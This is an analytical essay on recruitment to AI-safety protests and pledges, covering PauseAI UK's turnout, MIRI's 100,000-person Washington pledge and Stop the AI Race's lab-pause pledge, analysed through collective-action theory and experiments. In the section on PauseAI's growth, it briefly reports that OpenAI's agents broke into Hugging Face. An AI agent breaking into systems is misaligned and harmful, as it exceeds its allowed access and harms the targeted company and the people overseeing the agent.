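Oliver and Marwell's argument concerns whether the group gets its law, and it doesn't make the nurse any more likely to march. It also requires the committed few to find each other, which is why Oliver and Marwell stressed social ties as well as numbers. Winning a national law may take somewhat more effort than winning a local one, because it attracts stronger opposition. Still, the objection is strong for the AI campaigns, because they don't need most of the people who agree with them to take part. A low rate of participation does not by itself mean that they will fail.

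### What people do when they learn that others are going

If supporters stay at home because they are free-riding, learning that more people are going than they thought should make them less likely to go. If they mainly want company, or want to join something that will succeed, it should make them more likely to go. Researchers have tested this by telling randomly chosen supporters what other people actually planned to do.

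*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied the pro-democracy march held in Hong Kong every July 1. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students surveyed they thought planned to. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17 percent. Two weeks later they asked all the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers 1,234 students.

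| What the student had guessed | Did the researchers give the true figure? | Students who marched |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Too low | Yes | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | No | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
| Too high | Yes | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students went less often when they learned that more classmates were going than they had thought, and more often when they learned that fewer were. Both changes fit free-riding. The experiment examined these two groups separately. If it had only compared everyone who got the figure with everyone who didn't, the two effects would largely have cancelled out.

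The result rests on only 37 students who marched, according to the counts in the table, which are calculated from the published percentages. The fall among those who had guessed too low is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The evidence for the rise in the other group is much stronger. Students reported their own attendance, but they answered other sensitive questions frankly, including one about independence for Hong Kong.

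Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons for the pattern. The students believed that a bigger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown, so news of a large crowd could have frightened some of them. Going to a small march may also make a stronger statement about one's beliefs. Among students with similar politics, the more generous were more likely to march, as one would expect if some of them were considering the benefit to everyone.

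Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, ran a similar test with a major party in a Western European country. Eight weeks before a national election, 1,411 supporters answered a survey about the campaign without knowing that it was an experiment. Half learned that 37 percent of party members planned to knock on doors. The median guess had been 10 percent. Those who saw the figure planned about one day less of canvassing than the comparison group, which averaged just over four days. The party's smartphone app then recorded 13 fewer doors per person for those who saw the figure, 38 percent below the comparison group.

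The party itself had assumed the opposite. It had been sending supporters messages such as "Everybody goes from door to door!" to encourage them.

This result also has weaknesses. The drop in the number of doors knocked on is just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level, though a combined measure of plans and behavior is significant. Just as many people canvassed with the information as without it, so it mainly affected how much they did. If free-riding alone explained the result, supporters who had overestimated others' participation should have done more once they learned the truth. If anything, they did less, though that estimate is imprecise.

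Other studies found that participation encourages more participation. Cantoni and colleagues cite research finding that Chilean students were more likely to protest when their peers did, and that protest turnout rose in Russia as an online social network spread and in Africa as mobile phones did. These studies measured several influences at once, since a friend who goes to a protest may also tell you where it starts or offer to walk there with you.

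The clearest evidence that both reactions occur comes from Germany. For *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues recruited 1,464 people through Facebook before rival protests in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. In each city, the far-right party AfD had called a protest and left-wing groups had called a counter-protest. Each respondent saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout (10,000 or 5,000 in Berlin). The high forecast for their own side made AfD supporters about 6 percentage points less likely to say they would go, and left-wing supporters about 6 points more likely. Forecasts for the other side made no clear difference.

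These results mostly measure whether people intended to protest. The researchers asked people to send a photograph from the protest, but few in Berlin and nobody in Erfurt sent one. The effect in the Berlin photographs was in the same direction, but it was statistically significant only on the left.

### What might reconcile the findings

Social ties are the most promising explanation. In the canvassing experiment, the reduction came from supporters with weaker connections to the party, such as people who had never canvassed before, and mostly or entirely disappeared among those with much stronger connections. The left-wing protesters in Germany knew more people who had protested before than the AfD supporters did. They were also more likely to think of protests as fun, which was reasonable because Berlin's nightclubs had organized a procession with electronic music, while the AfD offered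 speeches. Having more people there makes a party more enjoyable but probably does little for people listening to a speech.

The effect of other people's plans also depends on who those people are. The Hong Kong students learned about the plans of classmates in general, and probably already knew whether their close friends were going. Expecting strangers to turn out can make a person feel unnecessary in a way that a friend's decision to go does not.

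The size people expect must matter too. Hong Kong students expected about 155,000 people at the march, so they could reasonably think their absence would make little difference. The London protest that da Rui and Fournes describe as the largest on AI safety up to mid-2026 had 300 participants, so few people can have stayed away because they thought enough others were going. At that size, news of a larger crowd seems more likely to encourage people than to put them off, but no experiment has tested this with a march so small. Campaigns would be wise to test such messages on part of their list before sending them to everyone.

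### What can get people to act anyway

Olson's answer was private rewards, and they do increase attendance. In 2017 the Hong Kong team paid randomly chosen students to help count the crowd at the July 1 march, which required them to attend. *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021) reports that these students were also more likely to march the following year, but only if enough of their coursemates had been paid too. The payments seem to have had a lasting effect because they got students to go together.

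An AI campaign could hardly copy this openly. A crowd impresses politicians partly because its members gave up something to be there, and Irreplaceable has already faced accusations of astroturfing for paying its organizers. Rewards such as training and friendship don't have this drawback. PauseAI tries to run meetings that leave volunteers more capable and better connected, but it has not published a test of whether this keeps them involved.

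Small groups with assigned tasks change *p* in a limited but useful way. A volunteer who has promised to bring the loudspeaker knows that there will be none without her. The psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of group effort in 1993 and found that people slacked less, or not at all, when they believed that their contribution was distinct and that others could see it. Many of these studies used short laboratory tasks such as clapping, so they are weak evidence of whether a person will stay for a year. The canvassing experiment provides some support from the field, since free-riding was weaker where local party branches were more cohesive, though those branches may have differed in other ways.

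PauseAI gives its volunteers clearly limited tasks for much the same reason. A group that does this risks becoming very good at tasks that have no effect on any law. Being indispensable to a leafleting stall doesn't raise a volunteer's tiny chance of deciding a vote in Congress.

Telling people that others will know whether they took part can raise participation substantially. Before a 2006 primary in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter showing which of their neighbors had voted in the past and promising an updated list after the election. About 38 percent of the people in those households voted, against 30 percent of those who received nothing. But the letter worked by threatening embarrassment over something most people regard as a duty. Few people think of marching against superintelligence that way, and a campaign that published the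 names of supporters who stayed at home would lose those supporters. A better model is Gwyneth McClendon's 2014 experiment at an LGBT pride rally, in which invitations promising the esteem of fellow members increased participation.

A campaign can also take supporters seriously by asking what they think. *Voice and Political Engagement* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues) reports that a European party asked a random group of its supporters which topics mattered most, and that those supporters then did more for the campaign, according to its app. A survey costs almost nothing, so this is probably the easiest of these remedies for an AI group to try. PauseAI has an advisory council where senior volunteers and chapter leaders can give their views, but most of its new recruits don't hold either role.

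Making small acts easier clearly gets more people to do them. For somebody who values her time at $30 an hour, a one-minute email takes 50 cents' worth of her time, so she needs very little satisfaction from sending it to make it worthwhile. People on ControlAI's mailing list seem to have written to lawmakers at a higher rate than the Dutch residents marched, although they had already chosen to join the list.

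People who have emailed a lawmaker may feel that they have done their part. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson et al., 2014) found that people who made a small gesture of support in private later gave more real help than people who had made none, while a small public gesture added little. An email to a lawmaker is fairly private, so people who send one may go on to do more, but only if somebody asks them to.

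Paid staff can make that request. They can also do the dull work that no volunteer wants, because a salary makes up for the effort that *D* would otherwise have to outweigh. Cantoni and colleagues cite an older American experiment in which a visit at the door persuaded about 16 percent of people who would not otherwise have voted to do so, compared with 1 percent for a letter. Volunteers can make such visits too, but somebody has to recruit them, train them and draw up the list of addresses. Conditional pledges instead remove the fear of being one of very few who turn up.

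### Donations are a free-riding problem too

A campaign that pays staff relies on supporters' money instead of their time, but a supporter still gets the same law whether or not she gives. Suppose $300,000 keeps a campaign's leadership in place for a year and raises the chance of a law by a tenth of a percentage point. A $100 gift then buys the nurse about three cents' worth of protection for herself. If she also counts the protection everyone else gets, the gift looks worth far more than $100, but that depends on the tenth of a percentage point, which nobody has measured.

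In a 2007 study, Dean Karlan and John List wrote to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal political organization in the United States and told some of them that another donor would match their gifts. The offer increased the money raised per letter by 19 percent. Matching each dollar with three dollars worked no better than matching it with one. Donors who were calculating their effect on the outcome should have responded more to the larger match, so the satisfaction of taking part in a successful appeal probably explains more of the increase than that calculation does.

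Unlike marching, funding can come entirely from one person. A single wealthy supporter could cover all of PauseAI's spending since 2023, which is Olson's case of a member who cares enough to pay for everyone. But if several wealthy people share the concern, each can wait for another to pay. Some also give to a research group instead because they think it will reduce the danger more, and Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that their movement could absorb money that would do more good elsewhere. These donors are not free-riding, and a matching offer is unlikely to change their minds.

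## Thresholds and pledges that depend on others joining

Some supporters of a campaign will join a march only if they expect a crowd. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how such people affect one another and showed that two groups with nearly identical opinions can produce crowds of very different sizes.

### Granovetter's hundred people

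A person's threshold is the number of others who must take part before she will join. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window whatever anyone else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The process continues until all 100 are rioting.

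Suppose the person whose threshold was 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks a window as before, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

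A small march is therefore poor evidence of how many people would have joined a larger one, and an organizer may gain more from finding someone willing to sign up second or third than from making the sixtieth person more enthusiastic.

The general rule is simple. Let *F(x)* be the number of people whose thresholds are *x* or lower. If *x* people are taking part now, *F(x)* will take part next, and the crowd stops growing when

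*F(x) = x*

In the altered square, *F(1)* is 1, so the riot stops there.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. When nearly everyone's threshold is close to 25, nobody goes first. As the thresholds spread out, the number of participants rises slightly, reaching about six when the standard deviation is just over 12. A tiny further increase in the spread brings in almost everyone. A movement can therefore grow suddenly without any sudden change in what people think. Critical mass, the number of early participants after which others join without further persuasion, also differs between crowds, and an organizer can't look it up in advance.

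The model assumes that everyone can see how many people have joined and that a stranger's presence counts as much as a friend's. Granovetter showed that giving friends more weight can change the result. The model also leaves out people who become less willing to join as turnout grows, as some of the Hong Kong students did when they learned that more of their classmates were going to march. Nobody has measured the thresholds of people who might march about AI.

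### How much the first contributions achieve

People may also wait because they think a small effort would achieve nothing. Whether they are right depends on the cause. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (1985), Oliver, Marwell and Ruy Teixeira argued that early contributions achieve the most in some causes, but in others achieve little until many people have joined.

Letters to a politician who has never heard from a constituent about AI probably have diminishing returns. The first ten might persuade her staff to read up on the subject, while the five-hundredth would add very little. Such an effort is easy to start but tends to stop early, because later supporters see that others have already done the most useful part. Oliver and colleagues found that if the keenest supporters contribute first, less keen ones have little reason to follow. An organizer should therefore ask lukewarm supporters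 to write the early letters and save the keenest for later, when only they will still think another letter worth writing.

Some causes work more like a strike, in which the first participants achieve almost nothing. If three workers in a factory of 1,000 walk out, they lose their pay and production continues. Such an effort fails unless a few people with unusual commitment or money carry it through this early stage. After that, each newcomer achieves more than the one before, and free-riding becomes less tempting. Organizers should look for those few people first, or find a way for many people to commit at once.

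Many causes probably combine the two, with a slow start, then a stretch in which each additional person adds a lot, then one in which each adds little. Campaigners disagree about where small AI marches fall on this curve. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), by the group's director, Joseph Miller, reports that a London march of around 300 people in February 2026 was covered by MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. That is a lot of publicity for 300 people, but the march was news partly because it was the largest AI protest yet, which would not have been true of a second march of the same size.

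### What a conditional pledge changes

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if enough others make the same promise. It lets people commit together, so that in a walkout, for example, no worker has to leave with only a few others.

Suppose ten neighbors each value something at $100, and they will get it if at least six of them pay $50 each. The table shows what one neighbor gains or loses, depending on what the other nine do.

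| Others who pay | She stays out | She pays, with no refund | She pays, with a refund if the plan fails | She pays, with a refund and a $5 bonus if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | $0 | −$50 | $0 | $5 |
| Exactly 5 | $0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 6 to 9 | $100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The refund, like a conditional pledge, removes the fear of acting alone. She no longer risks the loss in the top row, where she pays for nothing. But she is still tempted to free-ride, because in the bottom row enough others have paid and she would be $50 better off if she had not.

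The economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that refunds could be enough, in theory, to get a shared good funded. In their model, people choose how much to give and get their money back if the total falls short. If everyone knows how much the others value the good, and nobody chooses a strategy that is plainly worse than another, the group buys it whenever it is worth more than it costs. This works because the contributions add up to exactly the price, so anyone who gave a dollar less would lose the good. Ten neighbors might manage that, but thousands of strangers are unlikely to, because they can only guess how much the others are willing to give.

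Bagnoli and Michael McKee tested the idea in 1991 with groups of five and ten people, and most groups raised enough money to meet the target. Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker had found in 1989 that refunds helped, especially when the target was high, though many groups still fell short.

In an experiment by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1986), the temptation to free-ride was a bigger obstacle to contributing than the fear of wasting money. They gave each member of a seven-person group $5 and promised everyone a $10 bonus if enough members gave their money up. About half did so in the basic version. Offering a refund if the group fell short, which removed the fear of wasting the money, raised this to about six in ten. Another version had no refund, but if the group succeeded, the experimenters took $5 from those who had kept it, so nobody could gain by holding back.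 Well over eight in ten contributed in that version.

In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which adds the bonus in the last column of the table. If too few people sign, the organizer pays those who did. The bonus makes signing better than staying out in the top row as well as the middle one. If the plan needs all ten neighbors, the bottom row disappears, and signing is her best choice whatever she expects the others to do, but any one neighbor can then block the plan. If the plan needs only six, the bottom row remains, and so does the incentive to free-ride.

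Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas (2021) tested such bonuses in laboratory fundraising campaigns and found that they could raise the success rate by half or more. Paying the bonus only to early contributors worked as well and cost less. Participants had small sums at stake in short sessions, so the result may not carry over to a campaign that asks people to travel across the country on a date that hasn't been set.

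Outside the laboratory, such pledges have had mixed results. In 2005 a thousand people in Britain promised £5 a month to start a digital rights organization if enough others did the same, and the resulting Open Rights Group still exists. The Free State Project asked American libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed up. It reached that number in 2016, but only about 6,000 people had moved by 2022. The project shows that even when a campaign gets enough pledges, far fewer people may do what they promised, although moving house is much harder than marching.

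### The march on Washington

MIRI's planned march in Washington is the largest conditional pledge in the AI campaigns. Supporters pledge to come and call for a treaty banning superintelligence, and MIRI will schedule the march only if 100,000 people sign up. The campaign site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains that big marches can be very powerful, but small ones "can send the wrong message". MIRI would aim to give at least a month's notice, or less if an emergency had pushed the count past 100,000. If the pledges never reach that number, MIRI will put its effort into something else.

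By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, just over 1 percent of the target. The site also had 1,896 sign-ups for news about the march. The number of pledges may have risen a good deal since then, because the summer's AI incidents brought other groups many recruits.

The pledge should help somebody whose enjoyment of a march depends on its size. Going costs the nurse in Baltimore $150. Suppose she would get $160 worth of satisfaction from marching with 100,000 people and $20 worth from marching with 200. Without the pledge, if the march has a one in ten chance of being the larger size, she can expect $34 worth of satisfaction, so she stays home. With the pledge, she travels only if the march is the larger size, so going is worth the cost. But if she would get $100 worth of satisfaction from a march of any size, as in the earlier example, the pledge makes no difference, and she does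 best to stay home while 100,000 other people march.

The designer of the pledge page, who posts as Raemon and does not speak for MIRI, argued for it in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*. He doubted that small protests accomplish much, but thought 100,000 marchers would show politicians that they could speak out about AI without being lonely dissidents. At the time, 711 people had pledged. He wanted more than 1,000, which he considered the lowest number at which a visitor might believe the march could happen, so that pledges would start to attract more pledges.

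The number of pledges to march passed 1,000 by the end of May 2026, but it had grown by only 345 since February or earlier. At that pace, reaching the target would take more than 70 years. That projection is unfair, because the pledge is designed to spread faster as more people sign and MIRI had not yet put much effort into promoting it. Still, making a conditional pledge takes half a minute, and nobody has to travel unless the march will be enormous. If sympathizers were staying home mainly for fear of a tiny crowd, more than a thousand of those who had heard of the march would probably have signed. Perhaps few had heard of it, or many who had didn't want to go to Washington anyway.

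Comments on the post suggest that the number of pledges could overstate turnout. One commenter said that even with 30 days' notice, he could travel on fewer than half of the possible dates. Raemon expected most people who signed to mean that they would make a good-faith effort to come. Another commenter had entered his name twice and did not know whether the site had counted both entries. In the Dutch peace movement, about four in ten people who intended to march did so. At that rate, 100,000 pledges would produce about 40,000 marchers, plus anyone who came without pledging.

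Others objected to the page's statement that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. Some people want a ban because they think the danger is serious, but they are far less certain that everyone would die. One commenter pledged despite disagreeing with the book but suspected that many others would not. Raemon himself guessed that a march of 100,000 would need a broader message.

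The longest argument was about how many people the march needed. A commenter proposed starting with 10,000 in San Francisco, where many supporters already live. He argued that a march of that size would make the news and draw more people to the next one, as happened in Moscow in 2011, when a first rally against election fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and a second drew about twice as many. Raemon first replied that marches of 10,000 do approximately nothing. He then withdrew this and argued that building up in stages would take much more effort, because a small march and a large one would need similar work and the help of famous people, whose favors he did not want to use up twice. He also preferred to ask supporters for one large effort than to keep asking when they are already tired of political outrage. He added that even the first Moscow rally had at least 50,000 people.

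Moscow is a weak precedent for a movement that has drawn hundreds, but Granovetter's model favors starting smaller. People with thresholds of 50 or 500 would march now if somebody invited them, and people with higher thresholds would then see a real crowd. Under a single target of 100,000, the people who would march now have to wait, and people with higher thresholds see only a count of pledges. Another commenter pointed out that Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone, and that a small protest that leads nowhere probably sends no message, which is better than sending the wrong one.

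The higher number attracts some people. One commenter said he would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000. He and others suggested keeping the Washington pledge and adding separate, lower thresholds for individual cities. This seems the best of the proposals, because city pledges could start sooner and each one that reached its threshold would show how many of the people who pledged actually march. MIRI has said it might hold smaller marches elsewhere, but only alongside the large one.

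A cash bonus like Tabarrok's would be awkward here. Paying $5 to each of 99,999 disappointed supporters would cost almost $500,000, and it would reward people who signed up with several email addresses. The pledge also has no deadline, so it can never officially fail and the bonus would never be due. A deadline would help even without a bonus, because supporters would have a reason to recruit friends this month, and nobody would be relying on promises made two years ago.

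### A promise for company heads

Stop the AI Race also seeks a conditional pledge. It asks the head of each AI company to promise to pause if the others do, and by July 2026 the condition explicitly covered China. The pledge is meant to remove the fear of stopping alone, since a company that does so loses its customers and its lead while the danger from its rivals remains.

The request to labs differs from the Washington pledge because it needs every lab to take part. Nobody would notice if one of 100,000 marchers stayed home, so each can free-ride. A lab that refused to pause, or was caught secretly resuming training, would release all the others from their promise. Each lab therefore has a reason to keep its word if it prefers a general pause to a general race. But a single refusal is enough to prevent the pause, and a chief executive who expects a rival to refuse can make the promise for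 good publicity and never have to honor it.

If every company promises to stop training new models only after the others have stopped, they can all keep that promise forever while still training, because nobody has to go first. The promise should instead take effect once the others have made it too, on a date they all know, and somebody has to announce that the condition is met. The word "credibly" in the campaign's July wording covers part of this, because a company needs some way to check that its rivals have really stopped. An outside body would probably have to do the checking.

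In September 2026, Stop the AI Race called a march to San Francisco's City Hall to ask local officials to impose a pause on AI development in the city. A legal order would not depend on promises between competitors, but one from San Francisco would not apply to labs in London or China.

### PauseAI UK's bell curve

PauseAI UK expects advances in AI to bring in many of its supporters. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI. As AI improves, the evidence passes more people's thresholds. Miller therefore leaves mass persuasion to other organizations and concentrates on getting people who are already worried to act. He reported that attendance at the group's protests had doubled "approximately every 7 months", and described a scenario in which this growth continued until an AI catastrophe helped bring a million people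 to Westminster.

Unlike Granovetter's thresholds, these concern evidence about AI, so people become worried regardless of what their neighbors do, and no cascade follows. The model also describes who is worried, and far more people worry about AI than march about it. About two-thirds of American adults already want more regulation. If British opinion is at all similar, plenty of people passed some threshold of concern long ago, yet 300 marchers are only about one British adult in 180,000. Miller accepts that concern does not turn into organized action by itself, so the size of a march must also depend on a second set of thresholds, for taking part, which the bell curve doesn't describe.

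A bell curve of willingness to march would not produce a constant doubling time either. If the evidence advanced at a steady speed, the number of marchers would multiply quickly at the far edge of the curve and more slowly nearer the middle. If attendance took seven months to double from 300, it would take about a year to double from 500,000 to a million. The climb from 300 to a million would take almost nine years, compared with under seven if every doubling took seven months. The doubling time would stay constant only if the evidence accelerated at the right rate.

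Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and the organizer attended the first PauseAI protest in London, in 2023. Trazzi, who leads Stop the AI Race, questioned the doubling claim in a comment on Miller's post and gave his own rough figures for later protests.

The latest march, on November 21, 2026, went from near the BBC to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* both reported hundreds of people. Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, which appears to be about the same march, cited the only numerical estimate, about 1,000, from a correspondent of the Russian state news agency TASS.

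| Protest in London | Estimated attendance | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First protest, 2023 | 2 | Miller |
| November 2023 | about 20 | Trazzi |
| May 2024 | about 20 | Trazzi |
| Summer 2025 | a few dozen, or about 75 | Transformer; Trazzi |
| February 28, 2026, with Pull the Plug | about 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| November 21, 2026 | "hundreds", or about 1,000 | A News; TASS |

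Trazzi's main objection was that the February march combined two groups. Miller had posted that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were there in equal numbers, so Trazzi counted about 150 people who had come to demand a pause. He put turnout over two and a half years at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150, and did not think this clearly showed a doubling every seven months.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which counts are used. Turnout doubled about every seven months if it grew from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, or about every nine months if it grew to 150. Measured from May 2024, when turnout was also 20, the doubling times shorten to about five and seven months. Four or five rough counts aren't enough to determine which estimate is right.

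Miller conceded that Trazzi's points were "basically valid" and said he had not meant seven months as a precise figure, but he maintained that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. He thought 150 was somewhat too low, because more people had signed up through PauseAI than through Pull the Plug and many supported both. He said the 300 was also very uncertain, because people come and go during a march and in February no one could see the whole crowd at once. He attributed an unusually small protest in February 2025 to having been busy and putting much less work into it.

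If attendance doubled every seven months from 300 on February 28, it would have reached about 710 on November 21. It would pass 10,000 after about 35 months, in early 2029, and a million after about 82 months, at the end of 2032.

The best available count for November is 1,000, about 40 percent above the prediction. That is encouraging for PauseAI UK, but it is one journalist's estimate, and "hundreds" could mean 300 or 900. Attendance would be doubling about every 21 months if 400 people came, and about every five months if 1,000 came. The comparison with February may also understate PauseAI's growth, because press reports name it as the only organizer in November. Pull the Plug was recruiting for its own march, which would start at the BBC two weeks later (*Sign Up to March Against The Machines*). If PauseAI brought 150 people in February and 1,000 in November, its turnout doubled about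 every three months.

Even a perfect match with 710 would not show that the bell curve was right, because a trigger event came in between. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and in September Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. After the break-in, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a press report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Miller told Foot that three years of fairly steady growth had "suddenly" changed that week. Coxon's warning reached a great many people at once without making AI any more capable. Each of them could see that others were alarmed too, which is closer to a cascade than to evidence spreading gradually through a population.

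Trazzi also asked how likely the million-person march was. He guessed a 50 percent chance that the doubling would continue, a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster large enough to multiply the crowd by about 100, and a 10 percent chance that the government would act on the protest. Multiplying these gives 0.5 percent. Miller guessed that the chance of such a disaster was about 30 percent and that the government would be fairly likely to respond if one happened. If "fairly likely" means 50 percent, Miller's guesses combined with Trazzi's 50 percent for the doubling give 7.5 percent.

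Miller also forecast that PauseAI UK had about a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society if its staff and funding stayed the same, and about a 50 percent chance if it had ten staff. He counted anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at events. Because this forecast depends heavily on hiring, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress drives the growth. So is his remark that attendance always rises with the work that goes into organizing. A march of 10,000 in early 2029 would take far more organizing than a march of 300, and when he made the forecast, PauseAI UK had money only until the end of June 2026.

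## Making private concern visible

Someone who will march only if many others do has to guess how many would come. She may guess wrong, because people who worry about AI seldom say so in public. It is also easy to put off acting when the disaster that campaigners warn about hasn't happened.

### Why people hide what they think

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied people who publicly express a view they don't hold because they fear the consequences of honesty. He called this preference falsification. In a simplified version of his model, a person speaks up when

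*I > P(S)*

Here *I* is how much it bothers her to hide her view, *S* is the number of people who already express it openly, and *P(S)* is the penalty she expects for joining them, which falls as *S* rises.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks it should stop training larger models. Hiding this opinion causes her 3 points of discomfort. Speaking up alone would bring a penalty of 10 points in lost friendships and promotions, and each colleague who has already spoken up reduces that penalty by 1 point. She will speak once eight colleagues have, which brings the penalty below her discomfort. If an accident at the company raises her discomfort to 5, six colleagues are enough, even if her opinion of the company hasn't changed. If the accident also lowers many of her colleagues' thresholds, one person speaking up could start the kind of chain reaction that Granovetter described.

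Kuran used this model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. They knew their own opinion of the government but not how many of their neighbors were hiding the same one. Kuran accepted that the model can't be used to predict which quiet country will revolt next, because nobody can measure hidden thresholds in advance. Some countries are also quiet because their people are content.

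Kuran's account fits politicians and people in the AI industry better than it fits the general public. East Germans who protested risked prison, while members of the American public risk very little by supporting AI regulation, and about two in three Americans tell pollsters they want it. Da Rui and Fournes compare the position of politicians and people in the industry to choosing a restaurant for a date. A packed but ordinary place is safer than an empty one with a wonderful reputation, because nobody will blame you for following the crowd if the food is bad. Fournes saw the same thing in finance, where fund managers kept their clients if they lost money along with everyone else, but not if they lost it alone.

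### Do people know how many others agree?

People can also keep quiet without being afraid. If AI rarely comes up in conversation, they may not know that others share their concern. Pluralistic ignorance is psychologists' term for when many people hold a view but each wrongly believes that few others do.

The best evidence comes from climate policy. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults what share of the country supported each of four policies, including a carbon tax. National polls put actual support between 66 and 80 percent, but the average guesses were between 37 and 43 percent. People were no better at guessing opinion in their own state.

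*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps for 20 policies, such as requiring Congress to report on the long-term effects of its laws. Americans underestimated support for them by 28 to 46 percentage points. None of the 20 policies was about AI, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison of actual and perceived support for AI regulation. A pollster could do this cheaply by asking people in one survey what they want and what they think most others want.

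Some of the error may have little to do with politics. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes a survey by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. People guessed too low when the true share was high and too high when it was low. Law and colleagues had picked the 20 most popular of 50 policies, so this habit alone would have led people to underestimate support. But it can't fully explain the climate results, because people who only guessed toward the middle would not put support below half when it was two-thirds or more.

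If pluralistic ignorance stops people from acting, telling them how much support their view really has should get more of them to act. Law and colleagues showed about 400 people charts of the true support for ten policies. They then supported the policies more strongly than a comparison group did, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone acted on that support.

Tiede's team measured donations as well as willingness to give. They told some participants that 68 percent of people were willing to give 1 percent of their household income to WWF, a conservation charity. Those participants said they were more willing to give, but learning the figure had no obvious effect on what they gave. In another of the team's surveys, 37 percent said they would donate and 4 percent did. Participants had guessed that 23 percent would donate, so a campaign that published the true participation rate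 might disappoint people.

Other climate experiments had mixed results. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a trial in 63 countries, tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act, including telling them how many people in their country considered climate change an emergency. None got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. But when Peter Andre and colleagues asked each of about 8,000 Americans to split $450 between themselves and a climate charity, those who had learned how many others were trying to fight climate change gave slightly more.

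The clearest success comes from Saudi Arabia. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh. Most privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, and most underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told half of the men how many others actually agreed. Of the men who were told, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

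The results probably differed because the Saudi men worried about what other men would think, whereas giving to WWF carries little social risk. If so, an AI campaign would gain more from correcting misperceptions inside an AI company than among the general public, because an engineer may think her colleagues would laugh at her for voicing concern. A reasonable way to try this would be to survey the staff anonymously and publish the results.

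A message that changes people's opinions may not get them to act, which is another reason for campaigns not to judge a message by how many people agree with it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade almost 15,000 people. The chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on opinions did not predict their effects on actions. Providing information changed people's opinions, but there was no evidence that it got them to act.

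### Hearing it from several people

One statistic from a stranger may not be enough to move anyone. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who helped lead the 63-country trial, told Milligan that people might need to hear several times that most others agree, or to experience it directly.

The sociologist Damon Centola tested the effect of repetition in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people through health websites and gave each of them a few anonymous "health buddies" in an online community. In half of the networks, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too. In the other half, he assigned the links at random, so they led to distant parts of the network. People in both kinds of network had the same number of buddies.

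In each network, Centola first invited one person's buddies to register for a health forum. Whenever somebody registered, their buddies received a message too. Registration spread about four times faster in the village-like networks than in the random ones, and about 54 percent of people eventually registered, compared with 38 percent in the random networks. People in the village-like networks often heard from two or three buddies, and those who heard from a second buddy were more likely to register than those who had heard from only one. A virus would have spread faster through the random networks, because each infected person would have met people whom nobody else had reached.

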